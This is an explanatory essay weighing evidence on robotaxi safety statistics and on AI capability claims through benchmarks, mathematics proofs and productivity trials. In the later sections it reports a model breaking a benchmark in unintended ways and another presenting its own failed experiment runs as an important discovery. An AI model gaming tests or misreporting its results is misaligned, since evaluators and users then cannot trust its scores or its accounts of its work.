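It is hard to know whether driverless cars would have arrived as soon if everyone had been more honest. Investors told in 2012 that a large service was more than ten years away might have refused to pay for engineers. But Waymo relied for years on a rich parent company that could have paid for the work without public promises. Whether or not the exaggeration helped, customers bore some of its cost, at one point paying Tesla $15,000 for "Full Self-Driving".

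Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It once hoped to have that many Jaguars by about 2022. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis is now one of the targets in a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, which Tesla's shareholders approved in 2025. Missing this target could cost him a great deal of money, although he lost no pay for missing the 2020 date.

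## What counts as proof that a driverless car is safe?

Developers of driverless cars promised safety as well as delivery dates. A computer never gets drunk or tired, so they expected it to crash less often than human drivers. Anyone can check whether a robotaxi service opened on time, but the people who build and study these cars disagree about what evidence would show that the cars are safe.

### Safety in numbers and safety by design

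Between 2019 and 2021, Jack Stilgoe of University College London and his team interviewed 50 people in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States who developed, studied or made policy on self-driving cars. Like MacKenzie, he expected people close to the technology to know most about its uncertainties, and he hoped they would discuss these more openly in a long interview than in public. From the interviews, he identified two rival accounts of safety, which he called *safety in numbers* and *safety by design*.

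Supporters of safety in numbers think a good crash record is enough to show that a driverless car is safe, and that it hardly matters why the car brakes when it does. They think machines can improve on the human record of more than a million road deaths a year worldwide, and they look for figures that show it. When Google started its project in 2009, it offered its engineers large bonuses for completing about 100,000 self-driving miles in California, including ten difficult routes. One AI researcher told Stilgoe that self-driving cars would become three, then five, then ten times safer than people, and that governments would eventually make them compulsory.

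Supporters of safety by design have more often worked on other machines that can kill people. They see a prototype as a heavy robot moving fast among pedestrians. One of them suggested assuming that the car will cause a death and looking for everything wrong with it. These engineers want to know what happens when a sensor fails, which roads and weather the car can handle, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. A clean record would not satisfy them, because it may be due to luck, or the next software update may change how the car drives.

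The two groups clashed over neural networks, the learned programs that interpret what the car's sensors detect. One engineer said that nobody could take personal responsibility for a car if they could not explain its actions. An AI specialist at a start-up replied that people accept vaccines on statistical evidence without understanding how they work. That is a good reply, but vaccine makers must run controlled trials before selling a vaccine, while the best figures on driverless cars come from public roads.

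Developers also write *safety cases*, documents that set out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. These could combine both kinds of evidence, but one safety engineer complained to Stilgoe that early ones only collected reasons to think the developers had met their goal. Stilgoe's interviews show how experts argue, but not how many hold each view.

### Safe enough for what, and for whom?

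Stilgoe also used a public dialogue that the British government commissioned in 2018 and 2019, in which 150 people in five places discussed self-driving cars over three weekends. They knew that human drivers are dangerous, and many looked forward to the benefits, especially for disabled people. But they raised concerns that crash statistics do not cover. One woman asked how she could be sure she would be safe in a shared driverless ride late at night. Others wanted to know who would be accountable when something went wrong. One participant accepted that engineers would learn from accidents but did not want their family to be "those on the back of which the learning happens".

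Stilgoe concluded that "how safe is safe enough?" leads to two other questions: "safe enough for what?" and "safe enough for whom?" People may accept more risk from a service that lets blind people travel alone than from a luxury car that steers itself. Robotaxis also pose a risk to pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take it.

Hardly any of the participants can have ridden in a driverless car, so their views might be different now. But the woman's question remains. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Both used to work on safety at the taxi company Lyft and now work for other companies concerned with safety, so they have a stake in the subject. Still, they are right that a crash rate does not include a passenger being harassed at the kerb.

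### How many miles would it take?

The simplest test is to drive a fleet until its record is clearly better than that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how long that would take. The calculation is the same as for reactor accidents, with miles in place of years. If human drivers have a chance *p* of a death in any mile, a fleet must drive *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p* miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse. A fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

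In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

In June 2026 Waymo announced that it had analysed more than 220 million driverless miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the drivers of 2013 would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, and its chance of causing none would be

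*e*<sup>−2.4</sup> ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

So even 220 million miles without a death would fall short of the 95 per cent standard, because about 9 per cent of fleets with the human death rate would also drive that far without one. This figure is not the chance that the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers.

Waymo's record already includes a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault. With one death on its record, a fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to meet the same standard.

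The result also depends on which human drivers the fleet has to match. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a more recent American rate of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, about 222 million miles without a death would be enough.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more driving if its advantage is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that it was safer. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion.

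These calculations ignore all evidence except the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that nobody would develop a driverless car without precautions that already justify some confidence in it. Suppose track tests and simulations lead an engineer to think a fleet is equally likely to be as deadly as human drivers or only a tenth as deadly. The chance of it driving 220 million miles without a death would be 9 per cent in the first case and 79 per cent in the second. If it did so, she should be about 90 per cent confident that it is only a tenth as deadly. Evidence from design and evidence from the road can therefore support each other, provided the design evidence is sound.

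### Why smaller crashes give answers sooner

At 2013 rates, American drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths, 8 reported injuries and 19 reported crashes in 10 million miles. Deaths are too rare to compare over that distance, but injuries and crashes are common enough. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet could show that it matched the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, and the human crash rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash.

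Even these figures are imprecise when they are based on only a few events. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles, so the cars could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

Minor crashes are also an imperfect guide to deaths. A car might be excellent at avoiding scrapes in traffic and still fail to recognise someone lying in the road. Koopman and Widen add that one faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before engineers withdrew it, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. Human drivers make their mistakes more independently. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left a number of Waymos stuck at dark traffic lights at the same time. This was much less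 serious than a cluster of severe crashes, but a record of separate accidents would not have predicted it.

### Why miles and disengagements mislead

Companies like to announce how far their cars have driven. In April 2020 Tesla's head of AI told a conference that its cars had covered 3 billion miles on Autopilot, but a human driver was responsible for all of them. Some miles are also harder to drive than others. One of Stilgoe's interviewees pointed out that a hundred miles along a straight road between two intersections prove very little. Another said that a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert would not help him in London.

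A small mileage total can also sound impressive. In July 2026 Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). Waymo calculates that human drivers on the streets it serves in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a human driver would have a 29 per cent chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash. The word "notable" is also vague, and it lets Tesla judge which of its own incidents count.

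The other popular measure was the *disengagement*, when the software hands control back to a safety driver or the driver takes over. California required companies to report the disengagements that occurred in their tests, and one chief executive proposed measuring the industry's progress in miles per disengagement.

Suppose two companies have identical software. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which happens every 500 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, which happens every 5,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better on miles per disengagement only because it takes more risks. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easier roads. Five AI, a British developer, objected that the measure also misses failures too small to cause a disengagement.

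Near misses can still be useful. A 2018 RAND report, which Uber commissioned, recommended recording the minor errors that tend to come before crashes, so that engineers don't have to wait for people to get hurt. But someone would first have to show that cars with fewer such errors also have fewer serious crashes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo now publishes its crash rates alongside a human benchmark. Its latest results cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

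The human benchmark comes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods its cars use most. A national average would be misleading for both San Francisco and Phoenix, because by the researchers' calculation human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets Waymo uses and 1.95 in Phoenix.

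Police never hear about many crashes between human drivers, while federal rules require Waymo to report crashes that cause even slight damage. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, it would show about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

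Crash rates also depend on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police often count crashes, while a robotaxi company counts its own cars that crash. Comparing the two directly would make the robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human-driven cars.

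The table gives its results for the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
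| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, probably because its software can do little about an inattentive driver behind the car.

The figure for serious injuries and deaths needs the most care. Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also excludes crashes for which it could not get a police report in time. If three of those were serious, the reduction would be 90 per cent, which would still be excellent. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

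Journalists and Waymo's publicists have both overstated these results. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Waymo had 94 per cent fewer serious crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers travelling "identical routes". Waymo (2026) had originally announced the same percentage, but it compared its cars with drivers in the same areas over the same period, which is a looser match. In September Waymo called its newer data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. But 841 is Waymo's central estimate of injury crashes avoided, not a minimum. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 513.

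### Could something else explain the difference?

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure, which could lower their injury-crash rate without making them safer. Waymo replies convincingly that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little of the gap in injury claims between them and human drivers. In a study with Waymo covering 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found that the cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models.

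Other differences are harder to rule out. Waymo's researchers cannot match the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Their results also combine several versions of the software and come from cities with hardly any snow, so the same percentages may not hold on a freeway in a Minnesota winter.

Waymo employees wrote the main papers behind the method, but scientific journals reviewed them, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published a separate analysis of about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million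 miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often.

The results varied by city. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. If the police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are.

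The IIHS has no obvious reason to favor Waymo, so its study is the best evidence that Waymo's safety advantage is real. But the study relies on crash reports that Waymo files. Cruise filed a false one in 2023, so regulators need to check such reports.

### Tesla's comparisons

Most of Tesla's figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still needs a human driver. In November 2025 Tesla claimed "7x fewer major collisions" than the US average, which would be about 86 per cent fewer. Early in 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

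Tesla calculates the US average from the national mileage of all vehicles and a federal sample of crashes, so the average includes old cars without automatic braking and a different mix of roads and drivers from Tesla's. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman says that none of Tesla's November claims stands up to scrutiny and calls the document "marketing puffery".

Tesla has published a fairer comparison. Its *Article 39*, a page of evidence for its requests for exemptions from European vehicle rules, compares the system with manually driven Teslas that have the usual safety features switched on. In that comparison, the system has 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. So a good part of the "7x" seems to come from the cars and their owners rather than from the self-driving software.

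Even the smaller figure may overstate how safe the software is, because owners can choose to drive themselves in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. It also measures the software and an attentive human together, so it doesn't show how safe a Tesla would be with nobody at the wheel. If the human prevents nine crashes out of ten, the statistics can look excellent even though the software alone would be dangerous.

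Critics of Tesla can misuse its data too. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, cites a 186 per cent rise in airbag crashes off the highway in a year and says that crashes have grown faster than mileage. But the share of miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36 to 42 per cent. If the system had one crash per 10 million miles on highways and one per 4 million elsewhere, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 6 per cent, even if the software had not become any worse. Tesla would have to publish crash rates for similar roads over time to show whether it has.

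| Source | Who was driving | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Software alone | Human drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Waymo's software alone | Human drivers in the same four cities | 68% fewer reportable crashes |
| Tesla, November 2025 | Software with a human supervisor | US average | About 86% fewer major collisions |
| Tesla, European evidence | Software with a human supervisor | Manually driven Teslas | 40–69% fewer major collisions |

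The percentages look similar, but only the Waymo and IIHS results are evidence about a car without a driver.

### Is a better average enough?

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they deny that this is enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Few people would call that fleet acceptable.

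They call this *risk transfer*, because one group bears more danger so that others can have less. They also object to negligent driving. A court doesn't excuse a motorist who runs a stop sign just because he is careful on other days, and they see no reason to treat a computer more leniently. Their third objection is to what they call a *risk subsidy*. If a company adds automatic braking to a car and then adds self-driving software that makes it slightly less safe, the car may still be safer than the national average, and the benefit of the braking hides the software's harm.

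The school bus example is close to a real problem. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so the fault would not have shown up in a crash rate.

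People who would judge driverless cars by their average safety reply that delaying them also leads to deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that cars only 10 per cent safer than human drivers should be on the road, because more people would die if we waited for nearly perfect ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people had expected these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

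Adkins is right that comparing a robotaxi with perfection makes little sense. But the 10 per cent rule is hard to use, because nobody could tell in advance whether a fleet met it. By RAND's formula, proving a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Adkins's argument is much stronger for a fleet with a large, measured advantage like Waymo's. Waymo's results also partly address the worry about risk transfer, since pedestrians and cyclists gain at least as much as most other people.

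Much of this disagreement disappears when regulators have to make a specific decision. If NHTSA took every Waymo off the road because some had passed stopped school buses, some passengers would switch to human drivers, and more people would probably get hurt. That is a good reason not to suspend the whole fleet, but the fault still needs to be fixed. Waymo can keep operating while it fixes the fault, or avoid the affected routes until then.

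### Who changed the standard?

In 2009 Google's managers could set a mileage target for their engineers and count reaching it as progress. Incidents along the way stayed private for years because no law required the company to report them. RAND's statisticians later showed why test miles could not establish whether the cars were safe. In 2021 NHTSA made better comparisons possible by ordering companies to report crashes involving automated cars.

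Waymo developed much of the rest of the standard. In 2023 it argued that a fair test should compare driverless crashes with human crashes of the same severity on similar roads, and it later published the data. This standard favors Waymo, which has a very good record and far more driverless miles than its American rivals, while a newcomer would need years to meet it. It is still a better standard than total mileage or disengagements. Outsiders can now check the claim that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, which began as a promise to the public.

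Supporters of safety by design have had less influence on what the public sees. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough through its own safety process before it releases new software, and says its crash comparisons are not meant to establish this. Outsiders can therefore check the crash results more easily than the decision to put the cars on the road.

Even crash comparisons may become harder to check. IIHS researchers had to read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judge which ones a human driver would have reported. They warn that nobody can keep doing this as fleets grow, and they want the federal government to collect better data on crashes and mileage.

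## How good is the evidence for what AI can do, and have expectations run ahead of it?

Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because both use the same streets and have their crashes counted. A language model does thousands of different jobs, and nobody keeps a public record of how often it does them well. Most claims about what AI can do therefore rest on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that researchers give to different models and score in the same way.

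### How a score becomes a headline

Benchmark results have influenced AI funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 US military test of speech recognition in which the most advanced AI did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. According to the magazine, that result helped bring on an AI winter. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, the image recognition contest, by a wide margin, and investors came back. Quanta's claim that interest waned for the whole 25 years in between is too strong, since some groups kept their funding by doing well on tests like these.

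Companies now usually test their own models and announce the scores at launch. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. MindStudio, a firm that sells tools for building AI applications, pointed out that Astra had played with an adapter, software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Using the adapter was reasonable, because products like ChatGPT may well preserve a model's reasoning too. But OpenAI's chart compared Astra's score with those of older models that had played under less favourable conditions, so readers could not tell from the chart how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the adapter.

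The news site Latent Space reported on launch day that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said AGI was here. The ARC-AGI-3 team had been more careful, calling the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warning that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

Smaller details also get lost, such as how times were measured. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. Those times came from simulations, so an office that buys Astra because it is "47 per cent faster" may save a different amount of time on its own slow booking system.

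The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in five tries. If it gets ten independent tries at one problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89.

So one company can truthfully report 20 per cent and another 89 per cent for equally good models. Which figure is more useful depends on whether anyone can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with reliable automatic checks can throw away nine bad programs and keep the good one, but a manager who asks for ten market forecasts has no such way to choose.

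Human help is easy to leave out of a story about what AI has done. Somebody picks a problem that suits the model, words the request, notices when the model goes wrong and decides which result to publish. The Berlin team's video of a driverless car didn't show the man crouching with the emergency stop button, and a sentence such as "AI discovers new material" can omit the work of a whole laboratory.

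### Do benchmarks measure what they are said to measure?

Even a perfectly reported score may not mean what people think it means. Psychologists, who measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, use the term *construct validity* for the extent to which a test's scores are evidence about what the test is supposed to measure.

Thais gives an example of a test that lacked it. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined why BERT, a Google language model, did so well at picking the missing assumption in an argument. It scored 77 per cent, only a few points below untrained people. They found that BERT was exploiting words such as "not", which appeared more often in the right answers. When they rewrote the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as guessing. The original score was correct, but anyone who took it to mean that BERT could follow arguments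 would have been wrong.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such weaknesses. They started with more than 46,000 papers from leading AI conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Just over half (53.4 per cent) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

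Some tests also contain easier questions than their names suggest. Many researchers measure mathematical ability with the AIME, an American school competition. It bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score therefore does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. If a model would get 80 per cent of questions right in the long run, luck will still move its score on a 200-question test between about 74 and 86 per cent, nineteen times out of twenty. If a rival scores 83 per cent, a chart will show one model ahead, but nobody can tell from that test which is better.

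Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often. Their sample also ends in 2024, so it misses many of the benchmarks companies now quote. But *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a wider review of about 100 critical studies, found many of the same problems and added that commercial competition rewards record scores above other concerns.

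One way to check a test's validity is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions, *convergent validity* and *discriminant validity*. Convergent validity means that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Discriminant validity means that scores on those benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with scores for something else, such as writing stories. A "mathematics" test that tracks reading tests as closely as it tracks other mathematics tests may only be measuring how well a model reads the questions.

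The second condition matters because companies and journalists like single numbers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra ranked first at launch with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee broke the figure down in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167. So a company that chose a programming assistant by the overall ranking would have chosen the weaker one, according to these tests.

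Tests also contain mistakes. In December 2026 two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, Liang Yue and Eric Vance, ran twelve models through 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that companies have quoted for years. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the official answer was wrong for 63 of the 69 questions in dispute. This hardly mattered when models scored 60 per cent. But a model that answered all 5,406 questions correctly would get at most 98.8 per cent, and one that scored 100 per cent would be suspected of having memorised the answer key.

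Memorising is a serious worry because companies train models on much of the internet, where old test questions often appear with their answers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a check for it in *The Epoch Brief*. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of their games at the basic difficulty. The game is almost a decade old and their training data included a lot about it, so Epoch's researchers also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. Astra won 35 per cent of its games at the sequel's hardest setting. That is well below the roughly 95 per cent that the best human players win at that setting, but still far too high to explain by memory of the older game.

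Models sometimes score well on a test in ways its designers did not intend. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's own board-game benchmark. Epoch has since begun auditing other people's benchmarks. Of eight recent ones, it passed one and found three flawed. Too little information had been published about the other four for anyone to judge them.

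Benchmarks are still useful. Flaws such as wrong answer keys can make models look worse than they are, and progress on many unrelated tests at once is hard to explain by the quirks of individual tests. A benchmark gives good evidence that a model is better than its predecessor at the tasks in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence about tasks that look different.

### Mathematics, from a false claim to real proofs

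In October 2025, a large false claim about what AI can do in mathematics came from OpenAI. Capability claims should be easiest to check in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search the literature for answers, and one of them, Mark Sellke, announced that thousands of queries had turned up solutions to ten problems "listed as open". The problems were indeed listed that way, because Bloom did not know of any solutions, and GPT-5 had found papers that contained them.

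Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. His post presented a good literature search as ten mathematical discoveries and left out the thousands of queries involved. This distortion happened inside the company, before any journalist had covered the story. Bloom called it a dramatic misrepresentation, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it embarrassing. Weil deleted the post.

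Real results soon followed. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and a system from the company Harmonic solved one of Erdős's problems with a proof that nobody could find in earlier papers. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less by itself, though he warned that many of the remaining problems had simply received little attention. By autumn AI was solving problems that had received plenty of attention. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems no fast method can do slightly better than the standard approximations, unless many problems that look hard are in fact easy. AI then settled the Riemann hypothesis in November.

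Someone who remembered the Erdős affair had reason to doubt these announcements at first. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that AI has solved some famous problem, and that the company would announce a solution 95 times in 100 if it had and 5 times in 100 if it had not. By Bayes' rule, she should be 50 per cent confident after the announcement. If Weil's post convinces her to raise the 5 times in 100 to 20, the same announcement should leave her only 20 per cent confident. The false claim gave people a respectable excuse to dismiss the 2026 proofs, though nobody has measured how many did so for this reason.

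OpenAI's reputation did not have to matter for long, because the Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Doubters only had to check that the statement given to Lean was really the conjecture, and did not have to trust OpenAI or understand the proof. Anyone who still dismissed the proof because of Weil's post would have been judging the speaker when much better evidence was available. Most claims about AI have no equivalent of Lean, so a company's reputation still matters when judging them.

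In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, agree that AI can solve major problems in many fields. But they object to companies treating problem solving as a benchmark, because they see it as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

This objection concerns construct validity. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of a new insight, because a person could hardly do it without having an idea that others could learn from. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. If a machine can produce the answer first, the solution no longer guarantees that anybody understands more than before. The medallists add that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. Howlett reports in *25 winners of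 math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that their declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that understanding is what matters, but points out that mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. People could study an AI's proof together, as they did with that one.

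Mathematicians could tidy up the machine's work if enough of them wanted to. The medallists worry partly that few young mathematicians will choose to spend years doing so, and neither side has evidence about that yet. Both sides also have something to protect, since the medallists lead a profession that AI may shrink and Nguyen works for a company that builds AI. But their dispute has little bearing on what AI can do. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can settle hard questions when there is a sure way to check the answer, but much weaker evidence of how well it would choose a research topic or run a department.

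### Does AI make programmers faster?

A more direct way to test whether AI helps with a job is to have people do the job with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers brought 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude models that were then among the best available.

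Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The economists and machine-learning experts METR asked for predictions both expected a saving of nearly 40 per cent.

The trial had 16 participants, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 39 per cent. These programmers also knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer them than a newcomer. The trial's most useful finding is how badly they judged their own speed, because companies often support productivity claims by asking staff how much time they save.

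METR began a larger trial that August, with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished 18 per cent faster with AI, while new recruits finished 4 per cent faster. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, and METR itself did not trust them. Some programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. If programmers withhold the tasks on which AI would save them the most time, the trial will underestimate how much it helps. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding people up more than its figures showed, and began redesigning the experiment.

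In early 2025, expectations had run well ahead of what AI did for these programmers, though the tools were already catching up. People who still quote the 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about AI in general understate what AI can do, since the models in that trial are now far out of date.

### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his job over to AI. The AI failed all the tasks he set, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt that October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing a chart, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had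 one attempt and no human help.

People graded the results against a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of them on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra tested other models but set too low a limit on how much they could write while working out their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Fable had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to copy when it designed a graphic, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. Both did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

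Models that score 65 per cent may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the job. But a draft that fails the test can still save time. If a person takes ten hours to write a report and four to correct an AI draft, the draft saves six hours. Someone would have to measure the correction time, though, because people easily imagine such savings, as METR's programmers did.

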